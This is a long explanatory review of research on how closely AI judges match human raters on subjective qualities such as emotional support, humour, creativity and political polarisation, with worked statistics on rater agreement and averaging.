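Suppose ten people read the Harbour Street paragraph, and five call it polarising and five don't. Some of them may have been careless. The careless raters' answers will change if a researcher asks them again a week later, and adding more raters will reduce the effect of their mistakes.

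Raters may also disagree because the criterion is ambiguous. One reader may take "polarising" to mean one-sided and answer no, because the paragraph quotes both camps. Another may take it to mean likely to make people angry and answer yes. They might agree completely if the researcher asked these as separate questions. The researcher can address this kind of disagreement by defining the term, but not by adding raters.

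Finally, the readers may have different outlooks. The van driver and the cyclist can use the same definition, read with equal care and still disagree about whether the word "attack" is fair. Adding raters or improving the definition won't remove this disagreement, and a researcher shouldn't want to remove it, because it reflects how readers actually react.

AI judges can disagree for similar reasons. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had several AI judges score emotional-support conversations. When the researchers rewrote the scoring rubric to give judges definite things to count, the spread between strong judges' scores shrank by 85%, while a small, weak judge hardly improved. Most of the strong judges' disagreement had therefore come from the rubric. But changing a rubric this way can improve agreement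 and make the scores less valid. For example, judges that measure bias by counting loaded labels will agree about almost every article, but they will all miss the bias in a polite one that leaves out the other side's reasons.

### Matching the majority or the average

Most studies combine the human ratings of each text into a majority label or an average and treat the result as correct. This tends to cancel out careless mistakes, and it gives a clear answer to an editor who wants to know how the typical reader will react.

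An average can be stable even when individuals agree poorly. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n raters as

Rₙ = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Huang and colleagues put the usual correlation between two people's ratings of subjective qualities at about 0.45. At that correlation, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.80, and the average of twenty has a reliability of 0.94. Researchers can therefore get a dependable average by recruiting more raters, even when agreement between individuals is low.

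The average rating may still be the wrong target. If half of the readers give one article a 2 and half give it an 8, its average is 5, the same as for an article that everyone rates 5. A judge that gives both articles a 5 matches the averages perfectly but misses that only the first divides readers, which is what an editor worried about divided readers would most want to know. The average also depends on who the raters are. If ninety of them drive and ten cycle, it mostly reflects the drivers' opinions.

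The majority standard also explains how a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If 60% of readers find an article polarising, two readers chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random reader 60% of the time. This may be why GPT-4 agreed with human raters more often than they agreed with one another in Zheng and colleagues' study. The result suggests that GPT-4 predicted the common preference well, which is useful, but not that it detected something the raters had missed.

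### Matching the spread of views

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a single careful rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. They call this rating indeterminacy. Most studies make such a rater choose one answer, which loses information.

Suppose 100 people must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the Harbour Street paragraph is polarising. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 30 would accept either. If those last 30 split evenly, the result is 55 to 45. The result would be the same if 55 people thought only "yes" was reasonable and 45 thought only "no" was. Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't recover the underlying views from raters' answers unless the options cover every combination of reasonable answers, for example by including a "maybe" that raters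 must choose whenever they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

A judge could share these people's views exactly and still seem to disagree with them. If it answers "no" whenever both answers are reasonable, its forced answers will be 40% "yes" and 60% "no", and its majority answer will be the opposite of theirs. The researchers therefore recommend asking both people and judges to select every answer they consider reasonable. In this example, 70% would include "yes" and 60% would include "no". The best judge has the percentages closest to these, measured by squared difference. Users can then decide how to handle borderline cases. A cautious moderator, for example, might remove any post that at least half of the raters think could reasonably count as toxic.

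The researchers tested eight models as judges on 11 tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For toxicity, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Under the recommended method, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which texts to remove were 30% less consistent with people's. For the fluency of summaries, choosing a judge by how well it matched forced answers increased the error in the estimated share of fluent texts by 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1.

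These results depend on what share of the human raters who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The researchers had to assume this share because the existing collections contained only forced answers. They tried values in the range they had measured for the models, which for fluency was 10% to 53%. The recommended method was only slightly better than the best measure based on forced answers until the assumed share reached 20% to 30%. The study therefore shows that forced answers could seriously mislead researchers, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

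When only forced answers are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of answers instead of the majority label. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ hₖ log(hₖ / jₖ), where hₖ is the share of people who choose option k and jₖ is the share of times the judge chooses it when asked repeatedly. If people split 55 to 45, a judge that also splits 55 to 45 has a divergence of 0, while one that splits 95 to 5 has a divergence of 0.69. The usual method would score both judges the same because they have the same majority answer.

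The spread of ratings includes carelessness, so if four of ten raters are guessing, a judge that matches the spread is imitating their guesses too. The spread also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. A judge could say "yes" 55% of the time, as the raters do, and still be unable to predict that most drivers say "no" and most cyclists say "yes".

### Avoiding a single score

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to asking for a single answer when a word has several legitimate meanings. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning and bypasses the discussion people would usually have to settle it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no from the model doesn't show that.

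People and institutions also settle on one meaning all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models are different because they apply their choice on a huge scale, people tend to treat the models' answers as final, and there is usually nobody to appeal to. A rubric doesn't fully solve the problem, since some of its words need interpreting too. Under OpenAI's rubric for political bias, for instance, a judge has to recognise "legitimate viewpoints", which people of different political traditions would define differently. A definition can settle which meaning applies but still leave borderline cases.

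They argue that agreement among judges may be more troubling than disagreement, because it creates the impression that only one reading is correct. They describe a moderation system that applies several paraphrases of a policy to each case and refers the case to people when the verdicts differ. A newspaper could also keep disagreement visible by asking for separate scores for slant, hostility and the likely effect on readers.

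One objection is that an editor has to publish one version of an article and can't print a discussion of what "polarising" means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. Their paper illustrates the harms with cases but doesn't measure how common they are. Scoring each definition separately would help only if the judge followed the definition it was given, but Alloula and colleagues found that safety judges often kept using their own definition when the prompt gave them another.

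Separate scores are still worth the small extra effort because they at least make it clear which meaning the editor chose. They can also be combined with the other approaches. An editor could define slant, ask readers and a judge to score it, and then compare averages to learn about the typical reader or distributions to learn whether an article divides people. But the editor can't use agreement statistics to choose the meaning, because a judge's slant scores can closely match people's and still give no information about hostility.

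### Establishing trust without human ratings

Huang and colleagues consider people's ratings of emotional support too inconsistent to serve as a standard, so they try to establish trust in their model judges by other means. They had 49 models talk to GPT-5.5, which played someone seeking comfort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the conversations on nine qualities, such as naming the person's feelings accurately and holding back advice. Judges from five model families scored a subset of 297 conversations.

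The researchers replace human ratings with three "certificates":

1. **Reliability.** Judges from different companies should agree with one another. Their alpha was 0.91, and researchers conventionally look for at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.
2. **Cross-instrument replication.** A finding should reappear when other judges do the scoring. The correlations were between 0.47 and 0.63 for individual judges and about 0.84 for the five together.
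3. **Historical-footprint calibration.** Older judges should agree with the main one to the extent that they are capable. Five OpenAI models, released 5 to 17 months before the main judge, scored 30 conversations again. Their correlations with the main judge ranged from 0.37 to 0.62 and rose gradually with ability. If the judges only shared the habits of one period of training, the researchers argue, agreement should have jumped at some date.

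All three certificates rest on agreement among models, and the researchers acknowledge that the first two use the same five judges. Models trained on much the same text could share a mistaken idea of good support, and more capable models could share it more closely. The comparison with people is also uneven, because 0.84 is for five judges combined and 0.45 is for two individual people. By the Spearman–Brown formula, five people combined would reach 0.80. The certificates therefore show that the judges are consistent, but not that they measure what people mean by good support.

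With these judges, Huang and colleagues found that general ability doesn't carry over evenly to subjective behaviour. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for holding back advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average of all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen and not advise, this score rose by 3.46 points. The gain was 1.67 and 1.50 points when scored by two judges from other companies, so its size depends heavily on the judge. A simple count supports the finding that GPT-5 holds back less, since it gave unrequested advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1.

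This was the only large drop among 26 steps from one model to its successor, and newer generations usually scored higher. So "uneven" is a fair description, but the results don't show that general ability is unrelated to good support. They also concern how models behave rather than how they judge. A model that gives too much advice may still detect the same fault in another model's responses.

The comparison with human ratings is the weakest part of the case. The researchers applied their rubric to real support conversations whose participants had rated the support from 1 to 5. On 65 of these, the main judge's scores correlated at 0.40 with the supporters' ratings of the relevance of their own replies. The correlations were lower with ratings from the people receiving support, who are arguably better placed to judge it, at 0.30 for relevance and 0.17 for empathy. Yet the AI judges agreed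 closely with one another about conversations from the same collection.

Even 0.40 is too generous, because of the way the researchers calculated it. The short formula for Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a conversation's two ranks and n is the number of conversations. The formula assumes that there are no ties, but most of the participants' ratings were 4 or 5. If every supporter had given a 5, all the conversations would share the middle rank and the formula would give exactly 0.5, although identical ratings contain no information at all. Kendall's tau deals with ties better. It compares how many pairs of conversations the judge and the participants put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders, and 0 means that neither is more common. For the supporters' ratings it was 0.15. For the ratings by the people they were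 supporting, it was 0.20 for relevance and 0.08 for empathy.

Participants' ratings aren't a perfect standard either, because someone grateful for company may give clumsy support a 5. Ratings that barely vary will also correlate weakly with any judge's scores, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. Huang and colleagues plan to have at least three outside annotators rate at least 30 conversations, which would give them less sympathetic human ratings to compare with the judge's.

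## How closely do AI judges match people on subjective qualities?

AI judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with one another when raters can check a criterion against the text. They do much worse when the criterion depends on taste. The most direct evidence comes from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), in which the same AI judges and the same people scored the same answers on both kinds of criterion.

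### One set of answers, three criteria

The answers were 1,182 chatbot replies to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated every reply. "Task quality" covered whether a reply did what the question required, which a rater can largely check. The other two criteria were how acceptable the language was and whether the reply contained hallucinations (made-up material). The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

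| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Acceptability of the language | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

For task quality, an AI judge's correlation with a person was 88% of the correlation between two people. The figure was only 58% for language and 66% for hallucinations.

Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as subjective, which is debatable, since someone with enough time could look up whether a reply invents facts. The contrast also depends on a single checkable criterion. The results varied by language. In Bengali, judges agreed with one another much more than with people, and the two correlations differed by 0.227, but in Telugu the difference was 0.005.

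The five judges are no longer leading models, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The researchers tested the newer GPT-5.5 only on a separate set of medical answers, for which they couldn't calculate how well people agreed with one another.

### Comparing judges and people with the same reference

If the researchers had compared each judge with the average of the three people, the judges' correlation on task quality would have risen from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the 0.474 between two people, so the judges would have appeared to beat them. But the judges' scores would be exactly the same. As with a majority verdict, the average of several raters is easier to predict than any one of them. If J is a judge and H a person, the judge's correlation with the average of n people is

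r(J, average) = r(J, H) · √( n / (1 + (n − 1) · r(H, H)) )

With n = 3 and r(H, H) = 0.474, the square root is 1.24. Multiplying 0.418 by 1.24 gives 0.519, so the arithmetic accounts for the whole improvement.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing both the judge and one person with the average of the other two people. On task quality, the person's correlation with this average is 0.55 and a typical judge's is 0.49. The paper reports these correlations as angles, which carry the same information (cos θ = r).

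The same check changes how impressive a result on persuasiveness looks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge picked the argument that most people found more persuasive in 72% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. However, the 72% compares the judge with a majority and the 56% compares one person with another. On average, 65% of the people sided with the majority. If the judge does equally well on close and lopsided pairs, it should agree with a randomly chosen person about

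(0.72 × 0.65) + (0.28 × 0.35) = 0.57

of the time. The judge therefore predicts a person's choice about as well as another person does. This is still one of the better results for AI judges on a subjective quality.

### What judges share with one another

AI judges can agree with one another without matching people, though researchers often treat agreement among judges as a sign that the scores are right. In a study by Mukherjee and colleagues, five AI judges rating the acceptability of language agreed with one another as well as people did, at 0.36, but their correlation with people was only 0.21. The judges must have had something in common that people didn't share. For example, all five might reward formal grammar, while native speakers care more about whether a phrase sounds natural.

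The three correlations in each row of the table are enough to estimate how much of the judges' common view people share. Suppose that each rater's scores combine a view common to the group with individual quirks that are unrelated to anyone else's. The correlation between the judges' common view and the people's is then

c = r(J, H) / √( r(J, J) · r(H, H) )

The value of c would be 1 if judges agreed only because they saw the same quality as people. It is 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for language. The formula accounts for noise in both groups' ratings, so disagreement among the people can't by itself explain the low values.

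### Larger panels and extra training

If the judges' errors were unrelated, averaging several judges would cancel most of them. The next table compares how well panels of different sizes and the person set aside correlated with the average of the other two people. The correlations are converted from the paper's angles.

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
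| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Acceptability of the language | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Averaging two AI judges was enough to beat one person on task quality, but averaging five wasn't enough on the other criteria. Averaging removes the quirks of individual judges, but it keeps any views that the judges share with each other and not with people.

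By the usual formula for averages, a panel of eight or nine of these judges would match one person on hallucinations, and a very large panel would come close to one person on language. Mukherjee and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no panel, however large, could match one person on either. They assumed that each additional judge helps by a constant fraction of the previous gain, but in their own results for language this fraction rises from 0.43 to 0.64 as the panel grows.

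But a fairer comparison for a panel of AI judges is an equally large group of people. By the same formula, the average of five people would reach a correlation of 0.62 on language, compared with 0.38 for five AI judges. Adding AI judges helps about as much as adding people does, so the gap between equally large groups remains.

Panels look better at ranking chatbots than at scoring individual texts. In *Language Model Council* (2024), Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had 20 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, judge replies to 100 emotional dilemmas. The panel's ranking of nine chatbots was closer to the ranking by 102 people than any single judge's was. A ranking combines many judgments per chatbot, so mistakes about particular replies can cancel out, but this doesn't help an editor who needs a score for one article.

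Mukherjee and colleagues also trained three open models as judges, using people's ratings of the medical answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Before training, the models' scores were about a third as spread out as people's. Afterwards they were slightly more spread out, but the average correlation with people rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The models had learned to use more of the scale but little about which answers people preferred. A judge can widen its spread by turning 3s and 4s into 1s and 5s without changing how it ranks the answers.

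With human-rated examples in its prompt, one trained model reached a correlation of 0.18 with human ratings, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5. The dataset merges the ratings of 15 people without recording who gave which, so there is no way to measure how well people agree with each other, or how much of the gap between models and people the higher correlation closed.

### Results by type of quality

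In a much broader study, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues compared 11 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, with 20 collections of human ratings. They found that no model was best at everything and that the results depended heavily on the quality being judged. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average scores. "One person" is the agreement between a single rater and the combined human rating.

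| What the raters judged | Statistic | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, on six qualities | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Summaries of news articles | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Whether a reply fits a phone conversation | Spearman | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot replies on set topics | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chatbot replies in character | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.61 |
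| Safety of conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o also reached 0.82 when judging the reasoning in solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, although there was no human figure for comparison. Every model's correlation was low for "engagingness".

The human figures may be too high. The description suggests that the combined rating includes the rater's own score, which would mean each person is partly compared with themselves. The gaps for chatbot replies are probably too wide for this to explain them fully.

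When a model refused to answer, which was common on sensitive topics, the researchers substituted a random rating. Random ratings pull kappa towards 0, but they don't normally push it as low as GPT-4o's −0.24 on safety, so GPT-4o must have disagreed with people more often than chance would predict.

Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model agreed more with ordinary raters than with experts. They suggest that ordinary raters may rely on surface features, as models do. But the experts and the ordinary raters mostly judged different texts, so the experts may have had harder tasks.

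One collection of news summaries allows a better test because three experts and five online workers rated the same texts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports that two AI judges, one of them Qwen 3.5, agreed with the experts much more than the online workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. But on fluency, both the judges and the workers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

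Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the same summaries and a panel of small open models. For the seven models with at least seven billion parameters, the correlation with people's estimates of quality was 0.41 with all eight raters included and 0.69 with only the experts. Measured agreement with people can therefore depend heavily on which people are included. Experts are the right standard for some qualities, but a newspaper that wants to know what its readers find funny needs ratings from readers.

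### Stories and jokes

Creative writing has no correct answer to check against, and recent judges do poorly on it. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues gave judges 263 pairs of stories and other creative texts. People had preferred one text in each pair for qualities such as style and emotional effect. Guessing would match their choice 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched it 53% of the time, GLM-5.1 59%, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model from 2025, 64%. Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57% but slightly lowered the other two.

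Qwen3-32B was the better judge of stories, but GPT-5.2 was better at deciding whether a long analysis had reached the correct answer. On that task, GPT-5.2 was right 71% of the time and Qwen3-32B 46%. In this comparison, accuracy at checking answers didn't predict which model would judge stories better.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared how Llama 3.3 70B and 115 readers rated the creativity of 200 stories. Half of the stories came from a Reddit writing forum, and newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rest. On a five-point scale, readers gave the two groups almost the same average, 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. Llama gave every AI story a 5, so its scores could not be used to tell which AI stories were better.

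On the human stories, the judge matched readers best on elaboration (richness of detail), with a Kendall's tau of 0.31, compared with 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The readers' scores are a noisy standard, since each story had only about two ratings. Most readers were native Italian speakers who could choose a translation, so some may have rated a different text from the one the judge was given. Tutone and colleagues didn't test newer judges, which might make more distinctions among the stories.

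Humour is a more revealing test because a joke can fail completely. In the Japanese game Oogiri, players invent funny replies to a prompt. When asked what a taxi driver who has "awakened" would say, one player had the driver offer to make the traffic jam disappear. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected eight replies to each of 200 prompts, and four Japanese speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4. The correlation between the models' ratings of funniness and people's was 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

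With only four raters per reply, noise lowers these correlations, but it can't explain the results when the researchers attached popular replies to the wrong prompts. People gave these mismatched replies an average of 0.68 for funniness, compared with 2.56 for the most popular replies to the right prompts. Gemini gave the mismatched replies 3.29 and the matched ones 3.36, so whether a joke had anything to do with the prompt apparently made little difference to its scores.

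People's ratings of funniness most closely followed how relatable they found a reply, while GPT-4.1's followed how novel it rated the reply, and a joke can be novel even when it is out of place. The judges recognised that deliberately serious replies weren't funny, so they could tell whether a reply was meant as a joke, but they couldn't tell whether the joke was funny.

Two smaller studies of jokes are more favourable. *HumorRank* (2026) compared a Llama judge with people on 90 pairs of jokes and found no significant difference between how well the judge agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a considerable difference. In *HumorGen* (2026), a judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of 60 pairs. If there were no ties, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

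### What judges give weight to

The results on humour suggest that a judge can detect the same features as people but reach a different verdict because it gives more weight to different ones. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing judges with one another. They gave 50,013 pairs of chatbot replies to 21 models, including recent open ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Each judge chose the better reply, then answered separate questions about which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail or empathy.

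Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Nineteen judges split 8 to 11 over which of two replies to a request for a home workout was better, but all 19 found the same reply more specific. The 18 that gave consistent answers about insight all found the other reply more insightful. The judges disagreed about whether specific advice was better than insightful advice.

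To estimate what each judge valued, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to its choices:

chance of choosing reply A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d shows which reply the judge rated as having more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and b allows for a general preference for one side. The function σ again turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61, so the weights were fairly similar but far from identical. This similarity would help to explain why judges can agree with each other but not with people.

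The high agreement on attributes is partly due to filtering, because the researchers dropped comparisons in which a judge changed its answer when the replies switched places. This probably removed many of the hard ones. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which reply was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. Some of their disagreements are therefore about facts rather than priorities.

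Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute answers and fitted new weights to the preferences recorded in the collections. Agreement with those preferences rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5% to 72.0%. Wrong weights therefore explain part of the disagreement, but even after the change, the judges disagreed with more than a quarter of the recorded preferences. Some of those preferences came from AI models or benchmark answers, so the 72.0% doesn't measure only agreement with people.

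*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people using online debates in which the person who started the discussion confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. This is a stricter standard than asking which argument seems more persuasive, because it records an effect on a reader. Models and people responded to the same strongest cues, but models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Models also favoured replies with more formatting.

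### Questions on which people are divided

A judge's priorities matter most when there is no majority view for it to match. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which newer models have all since replaced.

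When models answered a question directly, they could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable, and they often called it debatable. The researchers then had each model write a short case for each side and judge the two cases against each other, with ties allowed. All five models were much more likely to pick a side when judging than when answering directly. For some moral, causal and linguistic questions, the researchers also knew how people's answers were divided. The more consistently a judge picked one side, the less its verdicts resembled this division.

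Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the models' neutrality is partly a facade. But the two tasks differed. A person can think that a question has no right answer and still find one essay about it better argued than another. The judge's instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth as criteria, and the researchers noticed that judges focused more on reasoning and presentation than on the position itself. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers instead of essays, its preference for one side largely disappeared.

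The study still shows a danger in using a judge's preferences between essays to measure which opinion people hold. When people are evenly split, the judge will clearly favor one side, even if it has the option of a tie.

### What the successful tasks have in common

AI judges tend to do well when the criterion points to something definite in the text, such as whether a recipe includes the oven temperature or whether a summary's facts match the original article. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), an AI judge and human reviewers compared 30 pairs of creative pieces. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.54 for which piece followed its instructions better and 0.08 for which was better written. The sample is very small, with only one reviewer per pair, but the difference is large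 and matches the pattern in Mukherjee and colleagues' results.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when people and AI judges rated chatbots' behaviour in 300 samples. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.60 for how guarded a reply was, but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. The study attributes the difference to how concrete each trait is. A reader can point to where a chatbot refuses to give an opinion, but judging deference may depend on how they interpret the tone of the whole reply.

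AI judges also agree more closely with people when the texts differ greatly. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) had people, GPT-4o and a Llama model rate how acceptable and how socially sensitive jokes were. Both are matters of opinion, but the weighted kappas between the models and people ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. The study deliberately varied who was joking about whom, and both people and models gave worse ratings to jokes by privileged speakers at the expense of marginalised listeners. Such a contrast is easier to detect than the difference between two decent jokes. The same models' kappas with people fell to between 0.13 and 0.19 when they rated whether a joke was consistent with its character.

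## Can AI judges score polarisation and engagement?

"Polarising" and "engaging" each cover several qualities, and a judge may score some of these qualities well and others badly. AI judges can place political texts on a left-right scale about as accurately as a small group of people, and they recognise open hostility fairly well in widely spoken languages. They are much worse at predicting what readers will do.

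### Four meanings of "polarising"

Suppose the newspaper that covers Harbour Street prints this sentence:

> Councillor Reed, who wants to let cars back onto Harbour Street at weekends, on Tuesday called the campaigners against his plan "spoilt children".

Whether it is polarising depends on the meaning.

| Meaning | Question | Answer for this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme position | How far is the view from the middle of opinion? | Not far, since opening the street at weekends is a compromise |
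| Partisan slant | Does the text favour one side? | Hardly, since the reporter attributes the insult to Reed and doesn't endorse it |
| Hostility | Does the text contain contempt for the other side? | Yes, in Reed's insult |
| Divisive effect | Does reading it drive people further apart? | Unclear, since cyclists may resent drivers more, or Reed may embarrass drivers into sympathy with the cyclists |

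A polite editorial demanding a national ban on private cars would be extreme and slanted but not hostile. A reader can find evidence of position, slant and hostility in the text, but researchers have to measure its effect on an audience to find out whether it is divisive.

### Position and slant

The evidence for AI judges is strongest for political position. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 to place texts on scales such as 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). They used 899 tweets by members of the US Congress, posted after GPT-4's training data ended, and had 597 people rate 30 tweets each. The best models' scores correlated with people's average ratings at more than 0.90. The researchers estimate these scores were as accurate as the average of about four people's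 ratings. Scoring the tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, while the human ratings cost £1,626.

Le Mens and Gallego also compared the models' scores with standards other than ordinary readers' judgments. For each of 98 senators, they averaged the models' scores for 100 tweets and compared the average with the senator's voting record. They also compared the models' sentence-by-sentence scores for 18 British party manifestos with political scientists' ratings. The best models again reached correlations above 0.90. The voting records are especially good evidence because they show what the senators did, not just how their tweets sounded.

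A high correlation is easier to get when the texts come from two opposing parties. Suppose Democrats' tweets average 25 and Republicans' 75, with a standard deviation of 12 within each party. Party then accounts for 25² / (25² + 12²) = 81% of the variation, so a judge that gave every Democrat a 25 and every Republican a 75 would have a correlation of √0.81 = 0.90. Le Mens and Gallego found that the best models also picked up differences within each party. Those differences matter most to someone scoring a single newspaper, whose articles probably cover a much narrower range than tweets from Congress do.

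These results don't show that judges can score extremity, which is the distance from the middle of the scale. If the middle is 50, tweets at 40 and 60 are equally moderate. A judge that scores everything 10 points too high would put them at 50 and 70, so the first would look centrist and the second twice as extreme as it is. The correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones would still be 1. Measuring extremity therefore requires checking where the judge puts the middle, and people with different politics may disagree about where that is.

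News articles also differ from politicians' tweets in that a politician usually argues for a position, while a reporter describes other people's positions and may favour one side by leaving out the other's reasons. An AI judge given only the finished article may not detect the omission.

One way to measure slant is to ask whether a writer treats both sides of an issue equally. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. A judge decided whether each model had been equally willing to help both sides. Before choosing a judge, the researchers tried three on the same 2,419 pairs of passages. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2%. Agreement between these two judges, corrected for chance, was low (kappa = 0.28).

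The reported kappa of 0.28 is low mainly because Gemini objected to far more pairs than GPT did, about 341 compared with about 68. Even if Gemini had objected to every pair that GPT did, kappa would have been only 0.30. A kappa of 0.28 means that Gemini also objected to all but about four of GPT's 68 pairs. The two judges therefore mostly agreed about which cases were worst but differed in how strict they were.

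The disagreements were concentrated in certain combinations of language and topic. In 258 pairs, Gemini rated the writer as more helpful to the "for" side, while GPT rated the two sides equally. These pairs came from 111 of the 224 combinations, whereas random disagreements would have been spread across about 155. The researchers checked 12 of the disagreements by hand and found that Gemini's rating was correct under their instructions in 11. In some cases, the writer had been asked for arguments against a position but listed them and then rebutted each one, and GPT apparently counted this as help. But the researchers judged these cases themselves, and no outside raters graded the pairs.

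The third judge, Cohere's Command A, seems to have read the compliance scale backwards. Its scores for how fully each passage complied with its request correlated negatively with the other two judges' scores (−0.35 and −0.49). Despite these problems, all three judges found the same general pattern. Writers were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, and they usually favoured the "for" side. Such judges can help researchers find the topics that get uneven treatment, but the percentage of uneven pairs depends heavily on the judge.

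### Hostility

The largest collection of texts labelled for polarisation mostly measures hostility. *POLAR* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2025) gathers more than 110,000 texts in 22 languages, mainly from social media, on subjects such as elections, wars and migration. It defines polarisation as growing extremity that increases conflict between groups, a definition that covers both position and effect. But an annotator can't tell from a single post whether opinions are growing more extreme or how readers will react, and the labels mostly describe how a text treats a group of people.

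Annotators first decided whether each text was polarised. If it was, they marked the kind of division (political, racial or ethnic, religious, gender or sexual, or other). In 18 of the languages they also marked the tactics used: stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation, extreme language, lack of empathy, and invalidation, which means denying a group's identity or existence. A text could have several labels. Agreement between annotators varied greatly by language, with a kappa of 0.13 for Burmese, 0.39 for English and 0.83 for Khmer.

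The researchers tested seven language models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, without giving them examples. None of the seven is a leading model today. The researchers scored them by macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for polarised and non-polarised texts. On the English texts, the models scored between 69 and 80 out of 100, with Gemma 3 the highest, while tossing a coin would score about 49. A much smaller model, which other researchers had built to detect hate speech on Twitter, scored just under 80 after training on part of the collection. In 16 of the 22 languages, the best of six small trained models beat the best of the seven prompted ones.

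For Khmer, the prompted models scored between 9 and 13. Annotators labelled 91% of the Khmer texts polarised, so a program that always answered "polarised" would score 48, and one that never did would score 8. The models must have labelled almost nothing polarised. They may know little Khmer, but the Khmer annotators also seem to have used "polarised" differently from the English ones. They marked vilification in fewer than 2% of the polarised Khmer texts, compared with 72% of the polarised English texts. So even when annotators agree closely, the label may not mean the same thing in every language.

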